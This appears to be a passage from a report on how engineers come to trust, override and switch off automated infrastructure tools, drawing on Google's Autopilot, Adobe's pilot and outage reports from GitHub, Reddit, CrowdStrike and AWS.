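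One such display shows a job with manual limits and a memory leak, a fault that makes a program use more and more memory. At about 17:30, the monitoring system began calling the on-call engineers because tasks were running out. They did not raise the limit until 19:30. Autopilot would probably have raised it in time, giving them a chance to find the leak before anything failed. The display showed the job's owner what she had missed by not using the tool, and evidence from her own system is more persuasive than a company average. The paper's authors chose this example, though, and the same kind of display would also show cases where Autopilot would have done worse.

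*Designing an Interactive Dashboard for Automated Cloud Resource Management* (Malik and Mahadik, 2020) describes the same reluctance on a much smaller scale at Adobe. Malik and Mahadik had built a tool that recommended how much computing power an application needed, and tried it with six teams that owned 20 applications. The owners hesitated to follow its advice because they feared slowing their applications down and didn't know how much capacity they were using. The researchers responded with charts of past use, a simulation of the recommended setting, a log of every change, and buttons to apply and undo changes. They also made the tool recommend slightly more capacity than its calculated optimum, because the owners were more comfortable with that.

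Full automation was possible, but Malik and Mahadik held it back and planned to introduce it in stages. Because usage data arrived a day late, they allowed at most one change a day so that owners had time to check the last one. To build trust, they had also added a slider for exploring different settings, but they removed it because most people left it at the default. Owners wanted to be able to check and reverse the tool's decisions, and apparently had little wish to experiment. The paper describes a pilot, and Malik and Mahadik left measuring adoption for later.

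Google went further than Adobe by letting owners replace Autopilot's decisions with their own. Some teams had spent years refining rules for their services, and others knew of a better signal than past use. The load on Google's file servers, for example, rises almost linearly with the total size of the files they manage. A "custom recommender" let these teams calculate the limit or the number of tasks themselves and leave the rest of the work to Autopilot. Three months after Google introduced this option, custom recommenders controlled 13% of the resources in its fleet. These owners overrode some of the tool's decisions but relied on it for the rest of the work, so neither "user" nor "non-user" describes them well.

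One group wrongly blamed Autopilot's memory limits when its job kept running out of memory after moving to Autopilot. A few weeks later, the group found a bug in its own program, which occasionally wrote to the wrong part of memory. The generous limits it had previously set by hand had hidden the bug. An owner who had switched Autopilot off after the first failures would have seen them stop and concluded that Autopilot was at fault.

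### What the 48% includes

At the time of the paper, Autopilot managed jobs that used more than 48% of the resources in use across Google's fleet. Because this figure is measured by resources, one huge service can count as much as thousands of small ones. The figure also combines several kinds of decision.

Google turned Autopilot on by default for all new jobs and for small existing jobs (up to a total of about ten machines). It warned the owners well in advance and let them opt out. Rzadca and colleagues report "practically no user backlash", which could reflect trust, but also indifference or a failure to read the warning. Owners of larger existing jobs generally had to opt in, so their choices are better evidence of willingness to rely on the tool.

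Autopilot was used most for batch jobs, which process data in the background without a strict deadline. Measured by processor use, 88% of them had it enabled. The Autopilot paper suggests that convenience may explain this, since owners no longer had to specify a limit. A batch job can also usually survive a wrong limit, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Both explanations are compatible with the prediction that people delegate more readily when mistakes do little harm, but the figure isn't enough to distinguish between them.

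Autopilot's other main function is horizontal scaling, which changes the number of tasks in a job, whereas vertical scaling changes the limits of each task. Its settings give more detail about what owners would delegate. Owners can let Autopilot add tasks immediately when traffic rises but make it wait before removing any. Among jobs with this setting, roughly 40% use a delay of two days and 35% use three days. An extra task wastes some money, while a missing one can slow a service down, so these owners let the software act freely where its mistakes would do them the least harm. Some of them may have just accepted a suggested value. Another setting controls how quickly Autopilot removes surplus tasks, and 98% of jobs use its default of one hour.

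The balance between horizontal and vertical scaling seems to be different outside Google. Rzadca and colleagues describe horizontal scaling as common, with all the major cloud providers offering it, as does Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. They describe vertical scaling as less common, although Kubernetes has a version that borrows directly from Autopilot's simpler method.

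Distrust is one possible reason administrators leave vertical scaling off, but there are also considerable technical obstacles. A larger limit may mean that a task no longer fits on its machine, so the system has to stop that task or a less important one and restart it elsewhere. Most of Google's jobs were built to survive this, with spare tasks that take over the traffic, but many other programs were not. Programs that run on the Java virtual machine also tend, in their normal configuration, to keep memory once they have taken it, so an autoscaler may save little. An administrator who leaves vertical scaling off for such a program may have correctly judged that the tool doesn't suit it, which is not evidence of distrust.

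## Incident reports of automation that was overridden or switched off

Companies' reports on their own outages sometimes show, to the minute, when someone took control away from a tool, because engineers reconstruct what the software did and how people responded. Usage records seldom capture that moment. Outage reports are the most detailed evidence of what follows an automation surprise.

### GitHub takes back its main database

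GitHub hosts programmers' code and uses databases to store related information, such as user accounts and comments. One database server, the primary, accepts new data, and the others hold copies. If the primary fails, a copy has to replace it, a switch called failover. In August 2012, GitHub installed a cluster of three servers with software that checked the primary's health and made this switch automatically. Less than a month later, GitHub (2012) had two outages to explain:

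1. On Monday 10 September, a change to the database's structure put more load on the primary than the operations team had seen from such changes before. The server failed its health checks.
2. The software made another server the primary and stopped the database on the first. The new primary had almost nothing in its memory cache, so it ran slowly under the same load and failed its checks too. The software switched back.
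3. An engineer turned on "maintenance mode", which disables health checks and automatic failover. The site slowly recovered.
4. On Tuesday, a developer noticed that the standby server was returning wrong results. Maintenance mode had also blocked the steps that would have connected it to its new primary, so its data was out of date.
5. The engineer turned maintenance mode off so that the software could correct this. Part of the software crashed, and the cluster split into two groups that each tried to choose a primary.
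6. At 8:19 a.m., the out-of-date server became a primary. Staff noticed and cut its power at 8:26, which took the whole site down.

The two outages lasted an hour and 46 minutes in total. During the seven minutes before staff cut the power, people without permission could open 16 private code repositories.

Monday's override stopped the harmful switching, but it also stopped work that the cluster still needed. The database administrators in IBM's field study had similar trouble when they interrupted a script halfway. On Tuesday, a day after disabling the software, the engineer turned to it for help. GitHub made a lasting change only after the second surprise, when it reconfigured the cluster so that its main database would fail over only if a member of the operations team started the process. According to the report, anyone on the team would have answered "a resounding no" if asked whether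 to make either switch.

This rejection was narrow. GitHub's *Recent Services Interruptions* (2011) describes how Pacemaker, the cluster software, had already moved the site's main load balancer on a busy Monday in January 2011 and exposed other problems, but GitHub went on using it. GitHub also kept Pacemaker on its file servers after the database outages, as Imbriaco (2012) mentioned when explaining a different outage in December 2012.

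Database specialists disagreed about the lesson. In *Automating master failover is possible but needs care*, Matsunobu (2012), the creator of another failover tool, advised against failing over merely because a server has too many connections, and against failing over repeatedly. Failover moves an overloaded primary's load to a server with a colder cache, which makes a second failure likely. On this view, GitHub's trigger was badly designed and needed to be improved. Planet MySQL's *Automated Database Failover Is Weird but not Evil* objected instead that people woken at 3:30 a.m. are not at their best either. During GitHub's outage, for example, staff responded to heavy traffic on its separate status page by increasing the number of processes serving the page from 8 to 90. These used up all the available database connections, and more processes crashed.

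### The failover comes back

By 2016, GitHub had automatic failover again. GitHub (2016) explained that it wanted to recover within 30 seconds, and waking someone to replace a failed primary took too long. It had also switched to a different tool, Orchestrator, and added several safeguards.

Orchestrator checks the copies as well as the primary. If it can't reach the primary but the copies are still receiving data from it, it does not fail over. GitHub tested this logic for a few months before letting the tool act on it, and kept rehearsing failovers after that. After one automatic failover, Orchestrator could not make another on the same cluster for a set period, such as 30 minutes, unless a person cleared the block. That rule would have prevented the second of the two failovers on the Monday in 2012. The tool also paged staff each time, so somebody reviewed the failover, but only after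 it had happened.

GitHub (2018) was very confident in the design by June of that year, reporting no false alarms and typical outages of 10 to 13 seconds. If a whole data centre lost contact with the others, Orchestrator would move the primary elsewhere. GitHub acknowledged that programs inside the isolated data centre could still write to the old primary, leaving two conflicting sets of data.

GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) describes an incident four months later, when maintenance work cut the link to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds. Orchestrator moved the primaries to the West Coast, as its configuration allowed. When the link returned, programs on the East Coast began sending their data across the country, and the delay was too long for many of them. Each coast also held some data that the other lacked, so GitHub couldn't simply switch back.

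Alerts began about two minutes after the link failed. Eight minutes later, engineers had found many clusters in an unexpected state, and a query to Orchestrator returned only West Coast servers. They first locked the software deployment tools to prevent further changes. They then chose to keep the data from both coasts and rebuild the East Coast databases from backups, although this would leave the site barely usable for many people. The disruption lasted 24 hours and 11 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the link failure.

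If the failover had needed a person's approval, the link would have recovered before the first alert went out. That doesn't make manual failover better overall. Suppose a person needs 15 minutes to wake up, diagnose a failed primary and replace it. Automatic failover then saves nearly 15 minutes each time a primary really fails, so it would take almost 100 such failures to offset October's disruption. This comparison understates the benefit of automation, because much of GitHub kept working during those 24 hours and a company with many clusters may have 100 failures sooner than one might expect.

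GitHub kept the failover but planned to let Orchestrator promote a new primary only within a region. The months of testing had apparently shown that the tool was good at detecting a failed primary. In October, it detected the isolation correctly but promoted a replacement that the rest of GitHub's software could not use.

Both outages also involved a conflict of goals. Automatic failover is meant to keep a database available, but in 2012 and again in 2018, GitHub's engineers accepted a longer or more severe outage to protect the data. They were therefore overriding the goal the tool was designed for as well as its decisions.

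In 2018, GitHub's engineers also paused webhooks, the automatic messages that notify other companies' systems of changes on GitHub, to limit the damage. When they restarted the queue, about 200,000 messages had passed an internal time limit while waiting, and the system discarded them. The engineers paused the queue again to extend the limit.

### A shutdown that Puppet undid

Reddit's autoscaler added servers when the discussion site was busy and removed them to save money when it was quiet. It also replaced servers that died. Each server registered itself in a shared directory called ZooKeeper, and the autoscaler treated unregistered servers as dead.

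In August 2016, Reddit's engineers were moving this directory to a new network. They stopped the autoscaler so that it couldn't interfere, then began pointing the servers at the new directory. Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, recalls in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture* that they were about a third of the way through when roughly a third of the servers suddenly shut down.

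Puppet, a tool that checks every half hour whether a server matches its specified configuration, restarted the autoscaler because the specification required it to be running. The autoscaler was still reading the old directory, which no longer listed the servers that had moved, so it terminated them.

Both tools worked as intended, but the engineers mistakenly stopped the autoscaler without changing the specification that Puppet enforced. With a check every 30 minutes, their override could last half an hour at most, and even a ten-minute job would have had a one-in-three chance of running into a check. They had no reason to look at the autoscaler during the move, since they had just switched it off.

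The team then relied on the same autoscaler to launch replacements, which was fairly easy for ordinary servers. But Reddit had also put its cache servers under the autoscaler's control. These hold copies of frequently used data in memory, and the replacements started empty, so requests that the caches normally answered went to the databases and overwhelmed them. The Register's *Reddit explains outage* (2016) reported that the site was down for over an hour and that the servers weren't running normally until three hours after the outage began. It also reported that the engineers had switched off ZooKeeper and that the package system had switched it back on, but Williams's first-hand account clearly identifies the tool as the autoscaler.

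Williams concluded that software that can destroy things should check how much it is about to destroy, and stop if the share is large. Caches shouldn't be under the same automatic control as servers that hold no data. Williams also advised using more than one safeguard when switching something off. An "exit" command at the top of the autoscaler's program, for example, would have made Puppet's restart harmless. Despite having lost a third of its servers, Reddit was building a second autoscaler by the end of 2017 that would not act on large numbers of servers at once.

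### An update that customers could not delay

The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. A program called a sensor runs on each machine. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike frequently and automatically sends the sensors new descriptions of suspicious behaviour.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the file 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024) quotes Microsoft's estimate that the fault affected about 8.5 million devices, including some at hospitals and airlines.

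CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a type of description, introduced in February, that had 21 fields although the sensor supplied values for only 20. In tests and in the first files sent to customers, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the sensor didn't need a value for it. One of July's descriptions did need the value, so the sensor tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20. Because the sensor runs at the core of Windows, this crashed the whole computer. A program called the Content Validator had checked the file and passed it because the validator was also designed for 21 values.

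CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) is unusually frank about why the company released the file. It cites a stress test in March, four earlier successful releases, and "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator". This was overtrust by the vendor, in Lee and See's sense. All four earlier releases had a wildcard in the faulty field, so their success provided no evidence about that field.

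Administrators at CrowdStrike's customers had very little chance to prevent the crash. They could run the latest version of the sensor or stay one or two versions behind, as cautious administrators often do, but this choice did not cover the description files. Administrators who stayed two versions behind still received July's file, and their machines crashed if their sensor version dated from February or later. They may well have believed that they had already opted out of this risk.

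CrowdStrike still sends descriptions automatically, but it now releases each one in stages and lets customers choose where and when to install it. If the first stage had contained 1% of the affected machines and CrowdStrike had noticed the crashes before starting the second, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Customers who delay the descriptions gain similar protection, with much the same drawback as delaying a patch.

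By 29 July, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again. CrowdStrike published both reviews within three weeks of the outage, too early to count how many customers would use the new controls or drop the product. Those figures would be better evidence of administrators' trust than the company's own actions.

### Amazon freezes its DNS automation

DynamoDB is a cloud database sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), and many other AWS services depend on it. Programs find it through DNS, the system that translates names into the numerical addresses of machines. AWS maintains hundreds of thousands of DNS records for DynamoDB and updates them automatically when it adds machines or machines fail.

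One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply the plans. They run in separate locations so that a local failure cannot stop all of them, and they use a lock to take turns. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) and a later conference talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on DynamoDB, explain what went wrong in Northern Virginia on the night of 19 October 2025. The plan numbers below are Howard's illustrations.

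1. The first Enactor picked up plan 110 and checked that it was newer than the plan in force. It then failed to get the lock several times in a row.
2. Meanwhile, the other two applied newer plans, up to plan 145.
3. The first Enactor finally got the lock and installed plan 110. Its check was long out of date by then.
4. Another Enactor, having finished plan 145, began its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans. These included plan 110, which was now in force, so DynamoDB's name no longer led to any address.
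5. Before installing a new plan, an Enactor has to save a pointer to the current one, in case anyone wants to return to it. There was no current plan, so every attempt failed and the automation could not repair itself.

Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) points out that each part involved was there to make the system more reliable: the multiple Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the updates that either succeed completely or change nothing, and the pointer for undoing a change. Even an administrator who reviewed each one carefully would probably have approved them all.

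The outage began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers took 50 minutes to identify DNS as the source. Howard described the difficulties in a talk, which Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* reproduces as an automatically generated transcript. Hundreds of alarms went off in Howard's team alone. One pointed directly at the cause, but people needed 15 minutes to find it among the rest. The plans had long machine-generated identifiers that tired engineers found hard to tell apart. Many of the team's repair tools also worked through the Enactor, the component that had failed. Bainbridge had warned that people who take over from automation lack a current picture of the process, and these engineers lacked some of the controls as well.

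AWS engineers restored the DNS records by hand at 2:25 a.m. About three hours later, they finished switching off the DNS automation in every AWS region, although it had failed in only one. They knew by then that the fault depended on timing but didn't know exactly how, so it could have occurred in any region.

Howard's team had designed the system to be safe to stop, since the existing addresses stay in place when there are no new plans. Howard explained that AWS adds capacity well in advance, so it could manage for a while without automatic updates. GitHub's maintenance mode in 2012 was not safe in this way, because stopping the software left one server falling steadily further behind.

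The team had a tested fix by 22 October, installed it in a first region by the 24th, and had the automation running everywhere again by the 28th. Ordinary testing was no use for this fault, which might not appear in a million runs. The team instead built a formal model, a mathematical description of every state the system can reach, and had software search it for states that break the rules. They used Amazon's AI assistant to help write the model and compare it with the running program. Some of the differences it found were simplifications in the model, but others had led to the fault.

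The model also showed that the original design was sound, but small changes over the years had introduced the problem. An administrator who judges a tool by its long record is therefore partly judging earlier versions.

AWS stopped a second piece of automation the same morning, for a much shorter time. Its load balancers, which share traffic among servers, automatically remove servers that fail health checks. As other services recovered, new servers entered use before their network settings had reached them, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed its checks. The software kept removing capacity that customers needed. Monitoring systems detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., and engineers disabled the automatic removal at 9:36. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m., once new servers were starting normally. AWS planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could remove because of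 failed health checks.

### Stopping for a repair and stopping for good

Automation stayed off for very different lengths of time in these reports, and two of the shutdowns are not much evidence of distrust. AWS disabled automatic removal by its load balancers for an afternoon and always meant to restore it. Reddit's engineers turned off the autoscaler as part of ordinary maintenance, before anything had gone wrong.

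In a post, Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator of kernel.org, which distributes the Linux kernel, described an outage some years earlier that took all of the site's systems offline. After hours of work, Ryabitsev-Prime traced it to an automatic update of a security component. The new version also needed an update to the logging software, but the machines had not installed that update because it had no "security" label. The logging software then hung, and everything that tried to write to a log waited for it. "That was the end of automatic OS updates on all critical path systems," the administrator wrote.

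| Automation | How long it was off | Safeguards when it returned |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's main database failover (2012) | Months or years; it was back by December 2016 | A different tool, months of tests, and a block after each failover |
| GitHub's failover between regions (2018) | GitHub planned a lasting restriction | None needed; failover within a region continued |
| AWS's DNS updates (2025) | Four to eight days, depending on the region | A fix checked against a formal model, and a restart in stages |
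| AWS's automatic removal of load-balancer capacity (2025) | Four and a half hours | A limit on removals, planned for later |
| kernel.org's automatic updates on critical systems | Apparently for good | None |

Three differences may explain why some of these tools returned within days and others did not. One is whether the people running the tool could repair it. AWS had written its DNS automation, so it could find the fault, correct it and check the correction. Ryabitsev-Prime depended on packages from other people, and fixing this pair of updates would not have prevented the next missing label. Most administrators who use a vendor's self-managing feature also depend on software they cannot repair themselves.

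Some tools are also harder to do without than others. A few administrators can update a site's critical servers by hand, and GitHub's staff could start failovers themselves when they were mainly worried about one database. Nobody could maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records by hand for long. AWS had to restore its automation whether or not its engineers trusted it, so the quick restoration is evidence of reliance but only weak evidence of trust.

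Engineers could explain some surprises sooner than others. The load balancers were responding to misleading health checks, and the danger passed when the checks became accurate again. Engineers did not yet fully understand the DNS fault when AWS stopped the automation worldwide. This fits the prediction that unexplained faults damage trust more than explained ones, but the DNS fault also did more harm, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the harm from the effect of the missing explanation.

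The theories also predicted that many administrators would leave a feature off long after its maker had fixed it, since one surprise can outweigh a year without problems. Kernel.org is the only case here that resembles this. GitHub, Reddit and AWS mostly responded by limiting what the tool could do, but they could inspect and change their tools, so they could regain confidence without running a suspect feature.

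During a 2026 outage, GitHub's engineers also had to restrain automation outside their own data centres. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* attributes the outage to a lack of capacity, but during the recovery, errors in its AI coding assistant, Copilot, set off a loop in which users' software automatically kept retrying requests. Engineers had to curb the retries before they could safely restore traffic. The measure was temporary and targeted one harmful behaviour, much like AWS's suspension of automatic removals for an afternoon. The Stack's *1 month 5 outages databases are under massive strain at GitHub* adds that database failovers under peak load have rarely brought GitHub immediate relief, so staff have often had to turn traffic away by hand. Matsunobu had warned in 2012 against failing over under load.

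### The VOID's 189 reports

The VOID, a public database of software incident reports, offers a larger sample than a handful of famous outages, which can't show how often people have to step in. Verica, which published the database's second annual report, said the VOID then contained nearly 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies.

For *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (2024), Courtney Nash, the database's head, searched more than 10,000 reports for terms such as "automation", "load balancer", "self-healing", "retry storm" and "alert". The search produced 459 reports, which Nash reduced to 189 after closer reading. Nash then used thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages with codes, revises the codes while rereading, and groups them into broader themes. The outages above can illustrate the six codes.

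| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | AWS's monitoring detected the failing health checks |
| Contributing factor | Reddit's autoscaler terminated healthy servers |
| Hindering remediation | AWS's repair tools needed the broken Enactor |
| Involved in solution | Reddit's autoscaler launched replacement servers |
| Manual intervention | GitHub's staff cut the power to an out-of-date server |
| Action item (a task for afterwards) | CrowdStrike added stages to its releases |

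Reddit's autoscaler appears twice because the same tool can both cause an incident and help to end it. It illustrates the first of Nash's three themes, that automation plays several roles in incidents. The other two are that automation can unexpectedly make incidents worse and that people remain essential to resolving them. People had to intervene in 75% of the incidents, or about 142 of the 189.

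That figure covers only incidents that a company chose to write about, so it should not be read as a failure rate. Companies have little reason to write about a self-healing feature that replaces a dead server at night without trouble. Suppose such a feature meets 1,000 faults, repairs 970 alone and needs human help with the other 30. If the company publishes reports on 15 of the 30 and 5 of the 970, people will have intervened in 75% of the reported incidents but only 3% of all the faults. These numbers are invented, but no analysis of published reports could rule them out.

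The search term "alert" can return reports about tools that only send messages and leave people to act, so the 75% may mix self-managing features with ordinary monitoring. A keyword search also misses reports that name a particular tool without calling it automation.

### What never becomes a report

Even very large companies publish few detailed incident reports. AWS's list of post-event summaries has seven entries between August 2019 and October 2025, just over one a year. The summaries cover major disruptions, so they would not include smaller surprises that led an engineer to switch something off.

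Companies also write their own incident reports, usually while trying to reassure customers. GitHub, CrowdStrike and AWS all apologised and listed improvements, but such lists can include plans that nobody outside the company will check. AWS wrote in its summary that it had turned off the DNS automation worldwide and would restore it after a fix. Only Howard's talk gave the dates of its return, so someone who read just the summary could have thought that a pause of about a week lasted much longer. Howard also admitted that the summary's phrase "unusual delays" had been too vague. Surfing Complexity praised the talk as AWS's most insightful public account of an outage, but regretted that its closing lessons left out how to make the next failure easier for people to diagnose. Administrators taking over from a tool would need that part most.

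Fear of blame probably shapes these accounts as well. The GitHub engineer who turned maintenance mode on and off described each decision in the first person, which is easier at a company that will not punish the author. Administrators who fear for their jobs may blame the outage on the tool or not report it.

The biggest gap in public reports is successful overrides. An administrator who notices a harmful change coming and switches the tool off in time prevents the outage that would have led to a report. Most overrides in public reports are therefore ones that came too late or caused new trouble.
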